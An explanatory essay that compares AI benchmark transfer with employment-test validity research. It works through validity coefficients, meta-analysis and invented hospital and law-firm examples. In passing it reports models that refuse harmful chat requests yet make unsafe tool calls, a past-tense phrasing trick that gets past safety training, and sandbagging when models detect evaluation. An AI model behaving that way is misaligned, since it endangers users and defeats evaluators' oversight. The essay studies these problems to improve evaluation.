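# Whether AI evaluation results hold in other deployment settings and populations

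## What it means for a test result to transfer

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and companies look at the scores before they buy. Regulators use them too. Reuel notes in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators that a model poses systemic risk. All of them care about conditions the test did not cover, such as other tasks, software and users. A result transfers if it still holds under those conditions. Industrial psychologists have argued about the same question for employment tests for most of a century. Their definitions and statistics fit AI testing fairly well, though with some gaps.

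A vendor might show a hospital that a model refuses most harmful requests in chat. The hospital then connects the model to software that retrieves patient records and drafts medication plans for its clinical staff. A bank might do the same with tools for wire transfers and trades. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory versions of both cases. The study paired each harmful request in plain chat with a version for a model with tools, and it used fixed rules to flag forbidden actions, such as pulling protected health data or skipping a required approval. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-14B refused similar shares of the harmful requests in chat (76% and 75%), but with tools, Llama made an unsafe call on 29% of them and Qwen on 54%. Across the five models in the study, between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it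 had tools.

The five models are open-weight and date from 2024 and 2025. The tool versions of the requests named the tools to use, so the wording changed along with the setting. The gap is probably not limited to those models, though. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) also found that safety in text did not carry over to tool calls in six frontier models.

The chat score was a precise estimate of how often each model refuses harmful chat requests. Each model faced 384 of them, and the margin of error on its refusal rate was at most five percentage points, so another batch written in the same way should give about the same rate. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call this step a generalization inference. Ordinary sampling theory supports it if the test items are independent of the model, come from a single distribution and are numerous enough.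 Broader inferences need extra assumptions, which they write as M(F) ∧ A → I. This means that measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, support an inference I. For the hospital, A has to include the assumption that a model which declines in words will also decline to act, which a chat test cannot check, however many prompts it contains.

### Test, criterion, setting and population

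A U.S. Department of Labor guide for employers uses the example of a millwright, a worker who looks after the machines in a mill. An employer tests applicants' mechanical skill and later records how well the people it hired service the machines. That later performance is the criterion, the outcome the employer wants the test to predict. In *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) lists absenteeism, turnover and job performance as common criteria, and warns that conclusions based on a faulty criterion may mislead the people who rely on them. In many studies the criterion is a supervisor's rating.

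The validity coefficient is the correlation, across the people tested, between test score and criterion:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is person i's test score, yᵢ is the same person's later performance, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A coefficient of 1 means the scores predict performance perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship with it. The Department of Labor gives .21 to .35 as typical for a single test and says coefficients rarely exceed .40. The U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Assessment Decision Guide* puts the practical ceiling at .50 and treats .30 as useful in most circumstances. At .30, applicants who score one standard deviation above average will perform, on average, 0.3 standard deviations better than the typical worker. That helps an employer with many vacancies, but the scores leave 91% of the variance in performance unexplained.

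A coefficient is also specific to a particular purpose and group. The Department of Labor notes that a test that predicts technical proficiency may not predict absenteeism, and that a test that works for managers may not work for clerical staff.

The same terms apply to AI benchmarks. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those fields. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it presented a GPQA score of 87% as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Reuel observes that one customer might take that score as a sign that the model can write a research paper, and another as a sign that it can help with high school homework. These customers have different criteria in mind. They also have different settings, which are the conditions in which someone uses the model: the task, the tools, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions),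 the surrounding software and the institution. Their populations differ too. A population is the people who use the model or are affected by it, with their own languages, skills and needs. A validity coefficient can't be calculated from one model's score. To calculate one for homework help, a researcher would need GPQA scores for many models, a measure of how well each model helps pupils, and the correlation between the two.

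| Hiring | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Model |
| Employment test | Benchmark or safety test |
| Job and firm | Setting |
| Supervisor's rating, absences, turnover | Behaviour in use, such as the rate of unsafe tool calls |
| Customers, patients and colleagues | Population |

In the last row, "population" has a different meaning from the one psychologists use. In employment research it usually means the people who take the test. In AI evaluation, models take the test, and the population is the people those models deal with.

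### Ranking transfer and rate transfer

A hospital choosing the safest of three models needs ranking transfer, meaning that the models that do better on the test also do better in the new setting. A regulator deciding whether to allow any of them needs rate transfer, meaning that each model fails as often in the new setting as it did on the test. The same scores can be good enough for the hospital's decision and badly mislead the regulator, or the reverse.

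| Model | Failure rate in the test | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1% |
| B | 0.2% | 2% |
| C | 0.4% | 4% |

The validity coefficient here is exactly 1, even though every failure rate is ten times higher in deployment than in the test, because the formula subtracts each column's average and divides by its spread. The hospital correctly picks model A. But a regulator with a ceiling of 0.5% approves all three models based on the test, and all three then exceed the limit. Over a million conversations, model A produces 10,000 failures instead of the 1,000 expected from the test.

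Failure rates can also transfer approximately when the ranking of models doesn't. Suppose three models fail 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2% of the time in the test, and 1.2%, 1.1% and 1.0% of the time in use. The test rates are within 0.2 percentage points of the rates in use, so they are still nearly as useful to the regulator, but the leaderboard ranks the models in reverse order.

Something like the tenfold example, though milder, occurs in real data. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs that was for years the standard test of image recognition. When researchers rebuilt it using the original collection procedure, models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their order. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who review this and later replications, conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more firmly than claims about absolute error rates. Patel, El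 Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, report a similar split from a contest among AI agents for industrial maintenance. On the planning track, the public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation ranked 20 teams fairly similarly (a rank correlation of 0.69), but average scores fell by 11.3 points. They also propose judging agent benchmarks by how well rankings carry over to new material. That standard is sensible for buyers, but the three models in the table would meet it perfectly because it considers only rankings, not changes in scores.

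Employers seldom need to distinguish between the order in which a test ranks candidates and the rates it predicts. An employer with ten vacancies hires the ten best scorers and needs only the order. Safety decisions more often depend on the rate. Carroll (2026) writes in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most safety evaluations before release give limited evidence about how often bad behaviour will occur afterwards.

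### What changes between the test and the use

Carroll gives three reasons for that weakness: tests cover too few cases, their prompts are unrepresentative, and models can generally recognize them as tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists similar requirements for evaluators: enough data to tell a real difference from noise, inputs that resemble those in deployment, and evidence that good behaviour extends beyond the test items. A larger sample helps with only the first of these.

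The mix of prompts alone can greatly change a model's failure rate. Suppose a model fails 20% of deliberately difficult prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones. It will fail about 10% of the time on a safety test where half the prompts are difficult. If difficult prompts make up 1% of real traffic, the same model will fail about 0.3% of the time in deployment.

Whether a result transfers also depends on the scaffold, the software developers usually wrap around a model to give it tools, memory and instructions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats generalization across scaffolds and situations as necessary for broad claims about a model's tendencies. People are often part of the system too. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) follows a typical argument through four distinct stages: a model's benchmark answers, the output of a product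 built on it, the work after a human has reviewed it, and the consequences. Good evidence about two adjacent stages does not automatically combine. If one study covers the bare model and the next covers lawyers checking memos from a retrieval product, the first result may contribute nothing to the second. Reynolds cites vendors who advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because of how the tools were built. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

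Users phrase things differently from test writers, and small differences can matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that putting a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training. Changes over time are easier to overlook. Even if the model stays fixed, its operator may rewrite the system prompt or add a tool, and users find new things to do with it, so a score from March may no longer apply to the product in September.

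Test results may also fail to transfer because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* describes experiments in which models underperformed during evaluations compared with other contexts, a pattern known as sandbagging. Job applicants always know that they are being tested, but when an employer compares their scores with a year of ordinary work, the resulting validity coefficient already accounts for that. AI evaluators mostly lack comparable data on how models perform in ordinary use.

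### Where the comparison with hiring is weak

The most practical difference is the small number of models. A large employer can test hundreds of applicants, while Gupta and colleagues had five models. If the models' chat refusal rates are the test scores and the share of tool runs without a forbidden action is the criterion, the validity coefficient is −0.13. With five data points, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.91 to 0.85, so higher chat refusal could strongly predict either safer or less safe tool use. Patel and colleagues have the same problem on the execution track of their contest, where the rank correlation across 13 teams was also −0.13, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.45. The mix of models matters too, since a narrower spread of ability usually lowers the correlation.

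Even those small counts overstate the evidence. Applicants are separate people, whereas many models share training data or descend from the same earlier model. Reynolds warns that shared lineage can make evidence less independent than it appears. Ten variants of one base model may provide little more evidence than a single observation.

Models are also replaced quickly. A psychologist can spend a year collecting performance ratings and still have the same workforce at the end. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and by October 2026 Gupta and colleagues were using Claude Opus 5 to grade their results. A slow, careful validation study may therefore describe a model that few people still use, and its value depends on whether the relation between test and criterion holds for the next generation of models.

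A bad hire does damage in one place because a person holds one job at a time, but a firm can copy one model into thousands of settings at once. Any flaw in the model then recurs wherever it runs, and Reynolds points out that such failures can be correlated and repeated without any single study observing the whole chain. Results from a thousand hospitals running the same model are not a thousand independent tests of whether a benchmark predicts performance, because the test taker is the same each time. But researchers can give one model identical requests in many settings and observe the setting's effect directly, which nobody can do with a human worker.

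### Three positions

Situational specificity is the view that a test's validity varies between settings because the settings themselves differ. On this view, a hospital needs local validation, which is a study of whether the test predicts the AI system's behaviour in the hospital's own wards with its own tools.

Validity generalization is the view that a test's validity carries over to new settings and that most of the differences between studies are artefacts of small samples and imperfect measurement. It is backed by a statistical procedure for pooling studies. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and colleagues (2017), who defend the view in *A Failed Challenge to Validity Generalization*, say that most if not all validities are positive and useful, with some variation among them.

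The third view is that transfer depends on moderators, which are identifiable features of the setting or population that change how well a test predicts. On this view, the hospital should find out which of those features it shares with the places where the test has worked. The Department of Labor similarly advises employers who borrow another firm's validation study to check that the two jobs demand similar abilities and behaviour and that the people are similar. O'Boyle, a management scholar, places the first two views on a continuum, where the answer depends on the research question and on whether the claim is about the direction of a relationship or its size.

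## The view that every setting needs its own test

For much of the twentieth century, industrial psychologists more or less took situational specificity for granted. Edwin Ghiselli, who collected validity studies of occupational aptitude tests, wrote in 1966 that the same test, given to workers in the same job, would very likely predict performance better in one organization than in another. In *The Uses of Psychological Tests in Industry* (1963), Albright, Glennon and Smith had suggested that this happens because jobs that seem the same from place to place often "differ in subtle yet important ways". DeSimone and Fezzey (2023), who quote both books in *Is it also time to revisit situational specificity?*, point out that Ghiselli knew about chance variation and differences in testing conditions. He still attributed much of the variation to real differences between jobs with the same name.

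Suppose a test of mechanical skill correlates .45 with supervisors' ratings of millwrights at one plant and .05 at another. The two jobs have the same title but involve different work. Millwrights at the first plant diagnose faults themselves, while those at the second follow an engineer's service schedule, so punctuality matters more there than mechanical insight.

Schmidt and Hunter, who attacked the doctrine in 1977, report that its holders usually thought employers could not find such differences by studying job descriptions. The holders believed that the makeup of good performance varied from job to job, and that human job analysts were too poor at taking in information to notice. If they were right, comparing two jobs on paper cannot show that a test that works for one will work for the other. The employer has to test its own workers, record how they perform and calculate the correlation,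 so local validation became the standard practice. Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993), who oppose the view, say in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods* that this belief in local studies prevailed in personnel psychology for more than 50 years. DeSimone and Fezzey, who are sympathetic to the view, also call it a predominant paradigm until the mid-1970s.

This view also has modern support. DeSimone and Fezzey cite a 2003 review in which statistical artefacts explained only about 22% of the variation between studies. In a 2011 review, 73% of pooled estimates had a standard deviation above .05 even after correction for artefacts. With an average validity of .30, a standard deviation of .05 would put most settings between .20 and .40, and one of .10 would put them between .10 and .50. Both reviews cover organizational research in general, so they don't establish how much the validity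 of employment tests varies. DeSimone and Fezzey add that the best predictors of performance tend to be specific to a job, such as work samples and tests of job knowledge.

### The same view of AI benchmarks

In AI, the argument began with the names of benchmarks. Raji and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that broad claims about a model routinely go beyond the particular tasks behind its score. By 2025 they were making a similar argument about medicine. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* reports their view that current benchmarks can't measure clinical ability. It also cites a review of studies that evaluated language models for health care, which found that only 5% used real patient data. Most tested medical knowledge, and very few tested whether models could write a prescription or summarize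 a conversation with a patient.

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, conclude from this that developers should use clinical benchmarks to find candidate models for further study, but never to justify deployment. They argue that the decision to deploy should rest on other evidence, such as prospective studies, which follow a system forward in real care. In one version of their abstract, they write that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish" readiness for deployment, and in another only that benchmarks often reveal very little about it.

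The milder wording fits their evidence better. They point to models that topped benchmarks but failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, and to others that had modest scores but helped patients. Such cases show that benchmark scores and clinical performance aren't perfectly correlated. But a test with a validity of .30, which employers would consider useful, would also produce many cases of both kinds.

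*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) gives a reason to expect benchmark results to hold less well in medicine than in coding. Developers can reproduce much of a programmer's working environment in a sandbox, a closed copy where a model can do no harm, but they can't reproduce a patient who leaves out a symptom or asks a confused question. Benchmarks also use stand-ins for the outcomes that doctors care about, and no benchmark, however well designed, can be used to check whether its own stand-in is a good one. On this account, a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good performance in the clinic.

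Some benchmark designers give similar advice about their own work. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a test of decisions in respiratory care, recommends that hospitals evaluate the exact model version and configuration they will use and repeat the validation after every update. A system that drafts follow-up instructions needs a different validation from one that reads CT scans. Hospitals should begin with silent trials, in which the system runs beside ordinary care without affecting it.

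Outside medicine, Chowdhury and Kumar argue in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* that companies should test each product workflow before release and again in production. Their main examples are GPT-5 failing to draw an accurate map of the United States and the coding agent Devin disappointing users after a strong benchmark result. These are anecdotes about systems that newer ones have surpassed, and Chowdhury and Kumar run organizations that provide evaluations. Their proposal is reasonable, but it needs stronger evidence.

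### How a chain of good evidence can fail

The most careful argument in this area concerns the chain from benchmark to consequences. Reynolds writes its central point, that good evidence for each link isn't automatically good evidence for the whole, as follows:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

C₁ could be the step from benchmark scores to the quality of a product's drafts, and C₂ the step from those drafts to reviewed work. "Warr" means the evidence for a step is good enough for its intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means taking C₁ and then C₂.

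The chain can break if one study doesn't match the next. Reynolds describes each end of a link by five features: what the researchers tested, the cases they used, the test conditions, the outcome they recorded and the time period. The end of one link has to match the start of the next on all five, or someone has to supply evidence that the difference is harmless. A developer and a law firm may both say they tested a model on "legal tasks" even though their tests differ on all five features.

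In an example from Reynolds, a fifth of a product's legal memos are still defective after lawyers review them, even though two favorable test figures are both correct. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant materials, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own cases. But the product misses a controlling authority, a case that governs the question, on 20% of requests. Neither figure covers these misses, because the benchmark did not test search and the lawyers checked only for invented citations.

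The legal research tools with the 17% hallucination rate are a real example of much the same mistake. The vendors based their claims on the trusted legal databases that their tools searched, but where a tool searches is not evidence of what it will write. Magesh and colleagues, who ran the evaluation that Reynolds cites, found that the vendors offered no empirical evidence for their claims. The hallucination rate exceeded 17% for both the LexisNexis and the Thomson Reuters tools, and the Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries. The evaluation was published in 2025, so current products may do better.

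The chain can also break when the two studies match perfectly. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft (defective or sound) and Z the state of the memo after review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B)

To predict the final memo from the benchmark score, an evaluator multiplies the probability of each possible draft state given the score, P(D | B), by the probability of the final outcome given that draft and score, P(Z | D, B), and adds up the results. A study of benchmarks and drafts supplies P(D | B), but a study of human review usually supplies P(Z | D), which averages over all the systems that produced drafts. Using that average is safe if the benchmark score doesn't help predict how well review works on a given kind of draft. Reynolds gives a reason to doubt this. Systems with high scores may make more fluent errors, which reviewers are more likely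 to trust.

In a hypothetical example of how badly this can go, two systems each handle 1,000 requests, and reviewers catch 90% of all the defective drafts. They catch only 60% of the higher-scoring system's defective drafts, because most of its defects are missing authorities, and 97.5% of the other system's, because most of its defects are invented citations.

| System | Defective drafts | Predicted defects after review | Actual defects after review |
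|---|---|---|---|
| Higher benchmark score | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Lower benchmark score | 160 | 16 | 4 |

The system that scored higher on the benchmark does write better drafts, and the 90% figure is correct, but a firm that multiplied the benchmark scores by that figure would still buy the worse system.

Reynolds leaves open the possibility of transfer. Researchers can extend a chain one link at a time if they sample the cases that the next link starts from, test the assumptions at the join and carry the uncertainty forward. The chain's conclusion then applies only as far as the links have been tested. This position is weaker than strict situational specificity because it requires evidence at each join without assuming what that evidence will show.

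### When a local study replaces the benchmark

An organization can also skip most of the chain. Reynolds constructs the example of an employment-law group in Ontario that wants a research assistant for two kinds of request. It takes one frozen version of the product and tries it on 200 past requests of each kind, first with ordinary search results and then with irrelevant cases mixed in. The group will approve a use if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the reviewed memos contain a substantive defect, and if no untraceable citation survives review. All of the results are invented:

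| Request | Search results | Defective drafts (of 200) | Defective after review (of 200) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | Ordinary | 38 | 1 | Supported |
| Termination clause | Irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice | Ordinary | 52 | 18 | Rejected |
| Reasonable notice | Irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | Rejected |

The best practical argument for local testing is that the group can approve one narrow use without deciding whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning. The study measures the outcome the firm cares about in the firm's own workflow, so errors in the benchmark no longer matter.

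The firm can't tell from the same study whether the benchmark predicted these results, because one product has only one benchmark score. To find out, it would have to run several different systems on the same requests. Even if a thousand buyers each ran a sound local study of one product, none would learn whether the leaderboard would have led them to the same choice.

### How much evidence comes with benchmarks

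Local testing would be less urgent if benchmarks came with good evidence that they predict something useful. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They looked for evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to, and found some in 53.4% of the papers. The reviewers were fairly generous, since they also counted authors who suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

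Figures are lower for the practices that bear more directly on whether results transfer. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. Designers relied entirely on easily available data in 12.3% of cases and partly in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues show why this matters with the AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark of old AIME problems is a poor guide to how a model handles larger numbers.

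These percentages are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged .52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also ends in 2024 and covers published research benchmarks, while many of the safety tests that matter for release are internal to AI companies.

A benchmark that nobody has checked for validity may still predict well. The review gives good reason to demand evidence, but that evidence doesn't have to come from the buyer's own site. In *Position*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), including Raji, argue that researchers can test empirically whether medical benchmarks capture the real tasks they are meant to represent. A benchmark that passed such tests in several hospitals would give the next hospital some reason to trust it.

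### Where the view runs into trouble

Advocates of local testing have to say where one setting ends and another begins, which is hard. In Reynolds's hypothetical law firm, a single office using a single product, review with ordinary search results cut the number of defective memos from 38 to 1 for one kind of request and from 52 to 18 for the other. A hospital could find similar differences between wards or between day and night shifts. Any local study groups together cases that differ, so it already relies on the assumption that results carry over among them. Schmidt and colleagues complained in 1993 that believers in situational specificity had never specified which features of a situation made validity vary. Without such a list, the boundary is easy to abuse, and Reynolds concedes that an evaluator can rescue a failing claim by narrowing it until it passes.

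The same difficulty applies over time. A study of March's users helps with April's only if the two groups are alike in the ways that matter. If subtle differences between two firms can invalidate a result, subtle changes within one firm can too, and an AI product may change much faster than a millwright's job. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) applies the view consistently by proposing tests at each site before deployment and at regular intervals afterward. Each result then has to hold for a shorter period, but it still has to predict what happens until the next test. Reynolds would reduce the work by repeating only the parts of a test that an update affects. The law firm could keep its request definitions, reference answers and scoring rules, and collect new outputs when the model changes.

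Local studies are also often too small. In the invented firm, one defective memo out of 200 was few enough for approval, but two left the question unresolved because the upper confidence limit rose from 2.35% to 3.11%. Even finding no defects in 200 cases would be weak evidence about rare failures, since the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the same level of confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a defect, more than many clinics or law offices could collect and score before the next model update.

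Employers have the same problem with local validity coefficients, which vary widely in small samples by chance alone. Schmidt and Hunter note that their earlier study with Urry found that employers usually needed far more workers in a validity study than psychologists had assumed. The 1993 paper also describes a more direct test of situational specificity. If real differences between settings cause validity to vary, repeated studies in one setting should agree. In two sets of such studies, the coefficients varied about as much as they typically do between settings.

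## The view that validity carries across settings

In 1977, Schmidt and Hunter presented a statistical model for deciding whether artefacts could explain why validity studies of similar jobs had different results. If artefacts could explain the differences, an employer might rely on other firms' studies instead of running its own. Schmidt and Hunter tried the model on four existing sets of validity coefficients.

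Their proposal overturned the earlier doctrine because it explained the doctrine's main evidence. Psychologists had inferred hidden differences between workplaces because their results varied. DeGeest and Schmidt (2011), in *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology*, argue that these psychologists didn't realize how much the results of small studies vary by chance. In many areas of research, a typical study had only about an even chance of detecting a real relationship, so about half the studies reported one and half didn't. Reviewers then looked for moderators to explain the conflict, mostly without success.

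Chance might even explain why a mechanical test correlated .45 with millwrights' ratings at one invented plant and .05 at the other. If the true correlation is .25 at both plants and each study covers 30 workers, a gap at least that large will appear about one time in ten. An employer relying on significance tests would conclude that the test works at the first plant and fails at the second.

### How the method works

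The method is a form of meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It starts by calculating the average of the observed correlations, r̄, usually giving larger studies more weight, and the variance of the correlations around that average.

The analyst then works out how much variance sampling error would produce if the true correlation were the same in every study:

Vₑ = (1 − r̄²)² / (N − 1)

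N is the number of people in each study. Sampling error is the variation that comes from which people happen to be in the sample, and its standard deviation falls by about half when studies are four times as large. Subtracting Vₑ from the observed variance leaves the variance that sampling error can't explain.

Some of that remainder may come from other artefacts. Inconsistent supervisor ratings lower the observed correlation, which equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability, a number from 0 to 1. Range restriction usually lowers the correlation too, and a separate formula corrects for it. The analyst raises the average correlation to undo both effects, then subtracts the variance that differences in reliability and range between studies would create.

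What remains is an estimate of how much true validity varies between settings. Analysts usually report it as a standard deviation, SDρ, together with a 90% credibility value:

credibility value = mean true validity − 1.28 × SDρ

The 90% credibility value is the value that 90% of true validities exceed, assuming they follow a normal distribution. Schmidt and colleagues called it the statistical "worst case" in 2017, although one setting in ten would have a lower validity.

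DeGeest and Schmidt describe 16 studies of one clerical test, each in a different organization. The samples ranged from 30 to 323 people and the correlations from .02 to .39, with an average of .20. Only half of the correlations were statistically significant. Sampling error explained 98% of the variance in them, and after corrections the mean validity was .32 with a standard deviation of just .01. The test was therefore probably about as valid in the organization with the .02 correlation as in the one with .39.

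### An example with AI models

Suppose ten hospitals each draw their own 12 models from a large pool and correlate the models' scores on the same safety benchmark with how safely they behave in use. The ten invented correlations are −0.01, 0.11, 0.30, 0.42, 0.50, 0.58, 0.67, 0.75, 0.81 and 0.87. Five of them are statistically significant, and the benchmark seems useless for predicting safe behavior at the first hospital but very good at the last.

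| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | | 0.50 |
| Observed variance | 0.281² | 0.079 |
| Variance expected from sampling error | (1 − 0.50²)² / (12 − 1) | 0.051 |
| Share explained by sampling error | 0.051 / 0.079 | 65% |
| Remaining variance | 0.079 − 0.051 | 0.028 |
| Remaining standard deviation | √0.028 | 0.17 |
| 90% credibility value | 0.50 − 1.28 × 0.167 | 0.29 |

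The observed standard deviation of the correlations is 0.28, and sampling error alone would give 0.23. Most of the apparent disagreement between hospitals can therefore be explained by comparing only 12 models at a time. In 90% of settings, the true correlation exceeds about 0.29, which is roughly the level that employers consider useful in a hiring test.

Validity generalizes in this example even though it varies. The middle 80% of hospitals have true correlations between 0.29 and 0.71, so the benchmark is a much better guide in some hospitals than in others. Schmidt and colleagues complained in 2017 that critics had missed this point by assuming that the average generalizes, rather than the whole distribution. A new hospital can expect the benchmark to help it choose between models, but it has no reason to expect a correlation of exactly 0.50.

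Unreliable measurement would change the figures somewhat. Suppose half the hospitals review so few cases per model that their measure of safe behaviour has a reliability of 0.64, while the others reach 0.96. A true correlation of 0.56 would then appear as about 0.45 in the first group and 0.55 in the second. That difference adds about 0.0026 to the variance, which brings the share explained by artefacts to 68%. After correction, the mean correlation rises to 0.56, the standard deviation is 0.18 and the credibility value is 0.33. The corrected figures describe how well the benchmark predicts a model's long-run behaviour, which matters more to the hospital than one noisy measurement of it.

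Ten hospitals are too few to estimate the remaining variation well. The estimated standard deviation is 0.17, but a standard 95% interval runs from zero to more than 0.4. The benchmark would work equally well everywhere if the true value were zero, but would be useless or misleading in about one hospital in ten if it were 0.4. Schmidt and colleagues call this problem second-order sampling error. A small sample of studies gives an unreliable estimate of how much correlations vary, just as a small sample of people gives an unreliable estimate of a correlation. In their own clerical data, artefacts "explained" 377% of the variance in one set of seven studies, because the seven results happened to be unusually similar.

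### Useful almost everywhere, or the same everywhere

Supporters of validity generalization make a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that a test has useful validity in nearly all settings of a given type. The strong claim is that, for a given kind of ability and similar jobs, true validity doesn't differ between settings. The hospital example supports the weak claim, though ten hospitals can provide only limited support. It neither establishes nor refutes the strong claim. A third of the variance is unexplained, but chance would produce this much scatter about 8% of the time even if all ten true correlations were identical.

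According to Schmidt and colleagues, by 1993 psychologists widely accepted the weak claim for tests of cognitive ability, but many were still reluctant to accept the strong one. The strong claim was always limited to similar jobs, so it doesn't imply that a test predicts equally well for programmers and warehouse workers. DeGeest and Schmidt report that the validity of general cognitive ability ranges from .74 in the most mentally demanding jobs to .39 in unskilled work. The equivalent claim in AI would be that a benchmark predicts equally well across different hospitals' discharge-letter systems, but it would not extend to a coding agent.

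Some of the best evidence for the strong claim comes from three projects in the early 1980s. In each, one research team used the same tests and performance measures in studies at many organizations and checked its data carefully. One project covered operators of electric power plants and another jobs in insurance. In all three, artefacts explained all the variance between settings on average.

Those projects avoided the errors and inconsistencies that arise when a literature is assembled from unrelated studies. But using one performance measure everywhere may also remove a real difference between workplaces in what counts as good work. One hospital may judge performance by missed allergies and another by unapproved orders. A benchmark could predict one of these outcomes better than the other, and a study that imposed a common measure would not detect the difference.

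The other direct evidence comes from the repeated studies within single settings. Their results differed about as much as results from different settings do. Schmidt and Hunter analysed these studies with colleagues in 1984 and 1985 and found that sampling error accounted for all of the differences.

This result is hard to reconcile with the old doctrine and its trust in local studies, but it is weaker evidence against a modern version. Small studies disagree by chance whether or not settings differ, and someone who understands this can still believe that settings also differ in real ways. Similar variation within and between settings is evidence against large differences, but small ones could easily go unnoticed. Schmidt and colleagues call the version they tested unsophisticated, though they add that some psychologists still held it.

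### The 1993 study

In 1993, Schmidt and colleagues reanalysed a large collection of validity studies for clerical jobs. The studies dated from the 1920s through the 1970s, and 68% were unpublished. They used only studies whose criterion was a supervisor's rating of overall performance. The data formed 32 groups, each pairing one of ten kinds of test with one family of clerical jobs, and they analysed each group before and after making three improvements to the method.

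The first improvement was a more accurate correction for range restriction. Older procedures multiplied every correlation by the same factor, but the factor should be larger for small correlations than for large ones. Using a constant factor made true validities appear to vary more than they do.

The second was to use the average correlation in the sampling-error formula instead of each study's own result. Suppose the true correlation is .20. If a study finds .40 by chance, using that result understates the study's sampling variance by 23%, while using a chance result of .00 overstates it by only 9%. The errors don't cancel, so the older practice attributed too little of the variation to chance.

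Finally, the team removed correlation coefficients, such as the biserial and tetrachoric, that vary more by chance than the formula allows for.

| Procedure | Variance explained by artefacts | Mean SDρ |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 70% | .150 |
| With better range correction | 70% | .133 |
| Also using the average correlation | 74% | .126 |
| Also removing unsuitable coefficients | 82% | .106 |

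For five standard abilities, including verbal ability and reasoning, the final figures were 87% and .097. Schmidt and colleagues argue that the real variation could still be zero, because six further artefacts remained in the data. These include clerical and computing errors, and differences in why firms made the ratings, some for pay decisions and others purely for research. The team estimates the effect of one artefact, which arises because the usual formula understates sampling error when employers hire only people who score above a cutoff. In simulations with 60 people per study and a true correlation of .40 everywhere, this alone would create a false SDρ of about .09, close to the .097 they found.

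That makes the strong claim plausible for these tests but doesn't prove it. The simulated studies used selection by a sharp cutoff on the test itself, and nobody had yet worked out the effect of the less direct selection that many employers use. The team also didn't measure how much of the variation in its own data came from the other five artefacts.

The results for typing and dictation tests do not fit the strong claim well. Across 40 studies in secretarial and related jobs, artefacts explained only 33% of the variance, and the remaining standard deviation was .32 after every refinement. The tests themselves may have differed more from firm to firm, since this category is broader than one like verbal ability. Whatever the reason, an employer could not have assumed that any typing test would work. The study's final conclusion covers only the standard abilities in similar jobs, where it finds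 essentially no real variation in validity. According to the study, the data fit equally well with a very small amount of variation, but the difference does not matter in practice.

### The argument over logic

The main logical objection had come seven years earlier, when James, Mulaik and Demaree (1986) argued in *A note on validity generalization procedures* that the method relies on the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If validity is the same everywhere, artefacts will account for the variation between studies, but finding that they do doesn't prove that validity is the same everywhere. James and colleagues said that other models might explain the variation just as well, and that many of the method's statistical assumptions were false.

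James and colleagues also criticized the usual decision rule, the 75% rule. Under this rule, analysts conclude that validity doesn't really differ between settings if artefacts explain at least 75% of the variance, on the assumption that the rest comes from artefacts they couldn't correct for. James and colleagues wanted to raise the threshold to 90% and have analysts acknowledge that their conclusions depend on assumptions. In the hospital example, artefacts explain 65% to 68% of the variance, so the strong claim fails under either threshold, though the weak claim still holds.

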